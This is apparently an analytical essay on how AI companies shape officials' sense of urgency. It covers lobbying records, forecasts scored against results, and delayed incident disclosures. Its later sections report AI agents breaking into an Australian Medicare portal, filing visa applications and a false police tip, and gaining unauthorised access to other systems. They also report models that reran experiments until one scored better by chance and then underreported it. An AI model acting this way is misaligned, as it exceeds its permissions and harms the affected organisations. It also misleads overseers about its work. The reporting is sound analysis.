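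Developers' own spending has nonetheless grown quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. These totals don't show which policies the companies lobbied for. The head of one advocacy group told POGO that all the money went toward opposing regulation, but the same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

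The registers also leave out many of the people officials are most likely to believe. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, someone is not legally a lobbyist for a client if lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of their work time for that client over three months. A chief executive who spends one week a quarter in Washington falls well below that threshold, as does a researcher who flies in to demonstrate a new model.

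In OpenAI's case this omission covers an important period. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* reports that the company at first relied on visits and testimony by Altman and colleagues, and began registering its own lobbyists only about a year after ChatGPT's release. It spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023. Judged by the register, OpenAI was a minor presence in Washington that year, although Altman, its chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

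Comments to agencies also don't record contact with the White House. Lobbyists working on AI policy had concentrated on the White House for more than a year before turning towards Congress in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). On 10 December 2025, technology executives met President Trump and his commerce secretary on television and pressed for measures to secure American dominance, including more exports of AI chips. They succeeded, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). An agency's docket would not include that conversation, a phone call or a private demonstration.

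In the one direct count of meetings that Wei and colleagues report, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Even a complete record of such meetings would omit what the companies said and showed. A briefing on a model's hacking ability and a briefing on its economic value would each count as one meeting about AI, though the first would probably raise an official's risk urgency and the second their capability urgency.

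## Company forecasts and warnings compared with later results

Little of what developers said in private briefings can be checked, but they have also made dated forecasts to senators, the White House and journalists whom officials read. By December 2026, several of those dates had arrived. The forecasts of AI capabilities have held up fairly well, though one was much too cautious. The two main forecasts of harm have not come true so far, but the deadline for one is still years away and the other is hard to test.

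### Biological weapons in two to three years

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an early forecast of AI risk. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in causing biological harm require specialised expertise not found on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of the time could supply part of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if suitable guardrails were not in place.

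Amodei's spoken sentence, quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, leaves out the written version's condition about guardrails. He then called the danger "a grave threat to U.S. national security". A senator who remembered only what he said aloud would have taken away a stronger claim than the written one.

Amodei got his date by projecting the inputs to AI. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to five-fold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Combined, these rates give growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or 180- to 8,000-fold over three years. Even the low end implies far more capable models. Whether a more capable model would enable a novice to make a weapon is much less certain, because growth in computing doesn't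 show how much a novice lacks besides knowledge.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the two-year version of Amodei's forecast, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. It is weaker evidence about the three-year version, whose deadline was July 2026, when models were considerably better.

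Anthropic's risk assessments moved in the opposite direction. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. Its September 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

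These assessments are consistent with the testimony but do not confirm it. Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgements, and a company can trigger a precautionary safeguard simply because it cannot rule out a danger. That requires much less evidence than showing that a model can supply every missing piece. The condition about guardrails also makes the forecast hard to test. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had already trained its model to resist dangerous requests, so the absence of an attack could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the danger was smaller than he thought.

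Whether the testimony inflated senators' sense of urgency about AI's risks depends on what an independent observer would have told them in July 2023. Some outsiders were also worried. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns with the Senate that March. At the July hearing, Bengio (2023) said in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach broad human competence, which was once thought to be decades or even centuries away.

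However, only Anthropic had the detailed evidence on biology. Amodei described the company's study in public only at "a very coarse level of detail", offered senators a private briefing, and said that the officials already briefed had all found the results "disquieting". This account of their reaction is his, not the officials' own. If it is accurate, this is one of the few recorded cases of a developer's private information increasing officials' sense of urgency about AI risk.

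### Powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House, which was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page of the same submission, the company wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a public post about the submission, Anthropic was firmer about the nearer date, writing that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Officials could therefore have thought Anthropic was describing a possibility or making a prediction, depending on which statement they read.

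Anthropic defined "powerful AI", so its forecast is easier to test than most claims about AGI. Under its definition, powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It would also use any interface available to a person working on a computer, work autonomously on tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

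In mathematics, AI has come close to meeting the first part of that definition and may have met it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

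In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems.

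Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, and models have done less well on ordinary office work that takes judgement. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

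The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These newer models had better supporting software, so not all of the gain came from the models. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

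That is a more than sixteen-fold rise in about 13 months, but the best agent still falls short of the human professional on most projects. Mollick (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the newest model. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and said Fable 5.2 was "almost" there but still well behind people in important areas.

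The forecast has partly come true by Anthropic's own definition, with a year left in the period it covers. The main gap is in the long, unsupervised work that a very capable employee does. An official who dismissed the forecast as science fiction in March 2025 was further from the truth than one who took it seriously, but an official who planned on having such a system by December 2026 would have been too early.

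### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei's most quoted risk forecast is about jobs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he told the outlet in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. The article paraphrases these figures. He clearly meant officials to hear them, since he said both companies and government had to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

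Unemployment was far below that level when the first of the five years ended. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, gives a rate of 4.2 percent for June 2026, and HRD America gives 4.0 percent for November. To reach the forecast's lower figure by May 2030, the rate would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years, which would mean about ten million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million.

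Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that the company did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. But he noted that hiring had weakened for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, the group Amodei had warned about.

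McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's office tasks also suggest that a model can do much of a job while the employer still needs the employee.

The forecast has also become harder to check against results because Amodei kept changing it. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, according to Lichtenberg, Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. A month later he again warned of lasting job losses. An official following his advice in 2026 would have heard at least two different accounts of how urgent the problem was.

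### A research intern on schedule, and discoveries ahead of it

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. His post, which timkellogg.me (2025) reproduces, called these internal goals and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling the first date "plausible". Anyone who repeated these goals to an official as predictions was making a stronger claim than Altman had.

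In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), published on schedule, OpenAI wrote that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of creating an AI intern. It defined an intern, which Altman's post had not done, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also disclosed that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

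OpenAI's next report, in November, showed that its agents had improved but still often needed help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's claim is fair by its own definition, since a human intern could also need this much supervision, but OpenAI both set the definition and assessed the results.

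Outside tests suggest that the 2028 goal is still some way off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, mostly by reusing older techniques, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

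Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Officials who receive AI-produced research findings will need someone to check those findings. Still, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and the independent evaluators at METR reached a similar view in November. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

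In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could effectively work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using them every day, at a cost of more than $600 a day at list prices. Zuckerberg's wording is vague enough to defend, but he seems to have been several months to a year early.

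One forecast underestimated AI progress. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of "more significant discoveries" from 2028. Its own model disproved the Erdős conjecture six months later, and the Yang–Mills proof followed in under a year. As a company selling AI, OpenAI had good reason to promise more, so the error counts against the view that developers always exaggerate.

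OpenAI's modest forecast for 2026 may not have been disinterested. In the same document, OpenAI argued that most present-day AI should face little additional regulation, and modest expectations suited that argument. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, an official who relied on the forecast would have felt too little urgency about AI capabilities.

### How independent forecasters did

Outsiders with no product to sell have not reliably made better forecasts than the companies. In its survey of researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked only about scaling up current methods and set no date, so the events of 2026 can't strictly refute the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, has collected forecasts that do have dates.

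In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3 percent, and AI experts at 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The institute later reviewed the forecasts for this question and three other AI benchmarks in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Across the four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and AI experts 24.6 percent.

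The experts' forecasts were closer than the generalists', but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. An official who believed a developer's claim in 2022 that AI had an even chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025 would have had an inflated sense of urgency about AI's capabilities, but a much better estimate than the superforecasters. At least for technical benchmarks, a bolder forecast from a developer than the outside consensus is therefore poor evidence of hype.

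The gap between insiders and outsiders remains large. In April and May 2026, the institute again asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. Anthropic's "powerful AI" has to excel in most disciplines, not all occupations, so the dates are not directly comparable, but this difference probably can't explain the whole two-decade gap. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress again, or it may be right that the last few tasks in each occupation will take much longer than the first ones.

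| Claim | Kind | Date made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: substantial risk that AI fills in the missing steps for biological attacks, without guardrails | Risk | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Trial of mid-2025 models found no significant help to novices; unresolved for later models |
| Zuckerberg: AI that works as a sort of mid-level engineer | Capability | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Probably early by several months to a year |
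| Anthropic: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Capability | March 2025 | End of 2027 | Partly met, strongest in mathematics |
| Amodei, via Axios: half of entry-level office jobs lost, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | Risk | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment 4.0 percent; softer hiring of young workers in exposed jobs |
| Altman: automated research intern | Capability | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
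| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Capability | November 2025 | 2026 and 2028 | Too cautious |
| Superforecasters: 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold | Capability | 2022 | End of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Capability | April to May 2026 | 2047 to 2050 (medians) | Open |

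### Sincere errors and self-serving successes

Developers have an advantage when they forecast their own products, because these forecasts are partly plans. OpenAI chose its target for an AI research intern, directed staff and chips towards it, and decided when it had succeeded. No company has that much control over how quickly employers reorganise office work or what a novice can do in a laboratory. This probably explains much of the difference between forecasts about products and forecasts about their effects, without any assumption about anyone's honesty.

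Amodei's jobs forecast may well prove to be a sincere mistake. In the same interview, he suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was "obviously" not in his economic interest. He also said that people who accused him of hype should ask themselves what would happen if he was right. But Axios pointed out that he had spent that day on stage promoting his product's ability to code, and a warning that AI will replace workers is also a claim to employers that it can. He could have been motivated by both concern and commercial interest, and neither affects how many people will be out of work in 2030.

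A self-serving forecast can also come true. A company might tell officials every year that a major advance is less than two years away because the message attracts investment. If an advance followed within two years of seven out of ten such forecasts, the company would be right 70 percent of the time. But officials would learn nothing from the forecasts, because the company would make them whether or not an advance was coming. A forecast is informative if the company would have said something different had its internal results been worse.

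Officials can better judge how far to trust a developer by looking for times when it lowered its expectations or published results that embarrassed it than by asking whether its last prediction came true. OpenAI's cautious forecast of November 2025 and its figures on how often agents need help are two examples. McCrory's essay, which contradicted his own chief executive, is a third. A record of only confident predictions would deserve less trust, even if most of them had come true.

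Risk warnings need to be scored differently, because a serious danger can be worth acting on even when it is unlikely. If Amodei's "substantial risk" meant a 20 percent chance, the danger would fail to appear four times out of five, so its absence in 2026 would hardly count against him. It would count heavily if he meant 80 percent, but he didn't give a number. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure its panels' errors only because it had made them state probabilities in advance. Anthropic gave no probabilities to the senators in 2023 or the White House in 2025.

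## Lobbying records and delayed disclosures as evidence of understatement

Critics who say developers play down AI's dangers usually cite companies' lobbying against safety rules and slow reporting of incidents. This evidence is hard to weigh because critics often treat three acts as one. A company opposes a rule when it argues that a government should not adopt it, perhaps because the rule is costly, badly designed or another government's job. It understates a risk when it tells officials that a danger is smaller than its own evidence indicates. It withholds a fact when it knows something that would change officials' views and doesn't tell them.

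A company can oppose a rule without making officials less worried, since it can be frank about a danger and still dislike the proposed remedy. Proving understatement requires records of both what the company told officials and what it believed, and lobbying records rarely show what it believed. Withholding information is easier to prove, because the main evidence is when the company learned a fact and when officials did.

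### OpenAI's papers to the European Commission

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, three of its employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine article, draws on the Commission's record of the meeting, obtained through freedom of information requests. The employees worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. According to a Commission source, they said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but they did not say what kind of regulation they wanted.

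In a seven-page white paper that September, OpenAI wrote that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but conceded that people could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, arguing that the law's labelling rules were enough. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting job descriptions, and freedom to make safety updates without a long official assessment first. OpenAI described its own precautions as "industry-leading" and appeared to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk class.

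OpenAI then got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal content. A new exemption covered systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

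Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the burden on makers of general-purpose systems, so nobody can say how much of the change OpenAI caused. The Parliament's text was only a position for the final negotiations. The law the EU adopted in 2024 put heavier duties on the most capable general-purpose models, including testing and incident reporting.

The papers show that a company opposed a rule, but they are weaker evidence that it understated a risk. "High risk" is a legal category that depends largely on how people use a system, and an independent observer in September 2022 might well have agreed that GPT-3 alone posed little danger. OpenAI told Time that it had written the white paper at the request of European policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

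OpenAI may have withheld a more important fact, that it had already trained GPT-4, a much more capable model. By its own later account, it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month before it sent the white paper, but the public didn't learn about the model until March 2023. Perrigo describes discussion of GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E in 2022, but none of GPT-4. If OpenAI's staff didn't mention it, the Commission was judging general-purpose AI by a model that the company had already surpassed.

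At a later meeting, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI came closer to understating a risk. It told officials that it could adjust an AI's instructions so that the AI would refuse, for example, to explain how to create dangerous substances. That was true, but published research has shown that users can get around such refusals with the right wording, so officials didn't have to rely on OpenAI to learn about this weakness.

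### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Altman spoke openly of the danger when he first testified to the Senate in May 2023, saying that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a licensing agency that could withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. One senator, quoted in The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance*, couldn't remember when companies had last come to "plead with us to regulate them". The same month, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon took this back.

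Leufer thought the company was asking for regulation in general while opposing any rule that a legislature actually wrote. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because Altman's licence would have applied only to the most powerful models, whereas early drafts of the AI Act could have put a tool for writing exam questions in the high-risk class. But OpenAI also risked much less by supporting his proposal, since Congress had no licensing bill close to passing and the AI Act was months from completion. His testimony was therefore weak evidence of concern, although senators heard a serious warning.

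When Altman returned in May 2025 to argue for light regulation, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow Europe towards requiring government approval before release. Altman said it would be disastrous. A licence is a form of prior approval, so he had reversed his earlier support for licensing. *How the Loudest Voices in AI Went From 'Regulate Us' to 'Unleash Us'* (Wired, 2025) also contrasts this appearance with his 2023 testimony. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" by some industry leaders at the hearing. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Altman was now "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn".

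Whether Altman also understated the risk depends on what he believed in 2025. He may have come to think that AI was safer, or that Chinese competition was the greater danger. He may also have kept his old fears but left them out of his testimony because the senators wanted to hear about winning. His silence would be understatement only in the last case, and his public testimony isn't enough to tell whether that case applies. In September 2026, he was again among the executives asking governments for regulation, this time at the United Nations.

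### Letters about state bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed it that August in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill.

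Anthropic, by contrast, asked Wiener in July to drop penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm and to hold companies liable for the catastrophes they failed to prevent. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic had therefore opposed parts of a safety bill while agreeing that the danger was real. In public posts that summer, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called existential risk an illusion promoted by a few think tanks. He had said the same for years, so his posts show disagreement about the danger more than concealment of it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

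A year later, as California's legislature considered SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter that did not name the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do" because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit when American rivals had to follow inconsistent ones.

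Lehane did not deny any risk, and his point about expertise is fair. But the federal agreements he wanted California to accept were voluntary, and three months earlier Altman had asked the Senate for light regulation. OpenAI gave each level of government a reason to leave binding rules to someone else or to keep them light. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, though it too said it would have preferred a federal standard.

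The Massachusetts Senate went further in July 2026 by passing an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. Independent evaluators would review each leading developer's models at least every 120 days for the risk of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop development. Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

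OpenAI objected that the Massachusetts reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. In making this argument, it treated those dangers as serious. It preferred the Illinois law, under which outside auditors check once a year that a company is following its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

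Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the bill's negotiators letters on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois. Google also opposed the independent evaluations, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected to a similar amendment in the Massachusetts House on practical grounds. They doubted that the standards and qualified evaluators for such audits existed, and said the state should first find out, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. They warned that audits would otherwise become "process for process's sake". The House passed its own version of the economic development bill without any frontier AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the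 first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, with a deadline of 5 January.

None of these objections to the Massachusetts proposal is a denial of the risk, but the proposal is relevant to whether companies withhold information. If reviews were published every four months, officials would no longer have to guess what a developer's silence meant, which is the central problem in the unraveling models. A company that opposes the reviews is defending its discretion over what officials learn, whatever its reasons, but its opposition doesn't show that it has a troubling result to hide.

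### What the right-to-warn letter alleged

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," published in June 2024, complained that AI companies withheld what they knew. It said the companies had themselves acknowledged risks as serious as losing control of autonomous systems and human extinction.

They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It had already said that it would release most former employees from agreements not to criticise the company.

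Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff, and six of those 11 withheld their names. The letter is good evidence about conditions inside OpenAI but much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. It also contains no specific example of a company keeping a fact from a government. Saunders, one of the signers, gave one three months later, when he told senators about the weak access controls around GPT-4. Disclosures of incidents in 2026 provided better-documented examples.

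### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some unpublished data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Ministers learned of the breach three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

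OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the incident. OpenAI had the incident on record for at least 29 of those days. For up to 54 days before that, it may not have known what its agent had done. That part of the delay would then be a failure of monitoring, which is serious for an agent with fewer safeguards, but it wouldn't be evidence that OpenAI withheld information.

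The government caused some of the remaining delay. OpenAI sent its notice, which described a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. A direct call to a senior official would probably have avoided this.

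Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after speaking to Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was also unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian government departments and found that "our models took actions we did not intend". It had offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, and had announced a new framework for investigating and disclosing such cases the week before.

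OpenAI doesn't seem to have understated the damage. Its email reported no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, and the government later announced that none had been accessed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was worried instead that the agent had broken in without being told to. Still, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

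Of the cases here, this is the clearest evidence of deflation. Once Australian officials knew about the breach, they set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. For at least 29 days, they were probably less worried than an independent observer with OpenAI's information would have been. Some of their later reaction was anger at the late notice, so that reaction exaggerates how much urgency the delay had suppressed.

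### Anthropic's incidents on government websites

In early October 2026, Anthropic told American officials that its models had misused government websites during testing and internal use. A State Department official said one model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force, saying the company had discovered the incidents in late September.

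Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September and did not mention the incidents. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one unnamed official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic informed officials on Thursday, 8 October, and published its own account the following evening. The company says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. The task force gave no exact date for the discovery, so it is unclear whether Amodei knew about the incidents when he met the president. If he did, he withheld this from officials for roughly one to two and a half weeks.

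The official's accusation is about timing, and the two sides largely agree about the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than security incidents the company had disclosed earlier. The State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked any of its systems. The task force nonetheless called the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent". Anthropic said it did not publicly name the organisations because they had asked it not to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

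Anthropic was slow to find one of the earlier security incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these, along with a fourth case from January, while preparing material in August for the outside evaluator METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

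Anthropic evidently did not hide the fourth case in July, because it had not yet found it. Any official who relied on the July count was still misinformed. The company found the case because it was assembling material for an outside evaluator, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before anyone outside has read the material.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When it disclosed |
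|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia |
| Anthropic model, visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October, to US officials |
| Anthropic model, fourth security incident | January | August | By 9 September, to affected parties and the public |

Axios' *They screwed us* (June 2026) comes closer to alleging understatement. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that after a report from Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's models, Anthropic first responded that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both sources are anonymous and each favours one side, so their accounts can't establish what Anthropic believed about the danger.

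Companies can also alarm officials about AI in general while telling them too little about particular events. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi reported this alongside the complaint about hiding the ball. Both complaints could be fair, because a warning about superintelligence may make a senator feel more urgency about AI's risks, but it doesn't help the State Department identify which of its visa applications came from a model.

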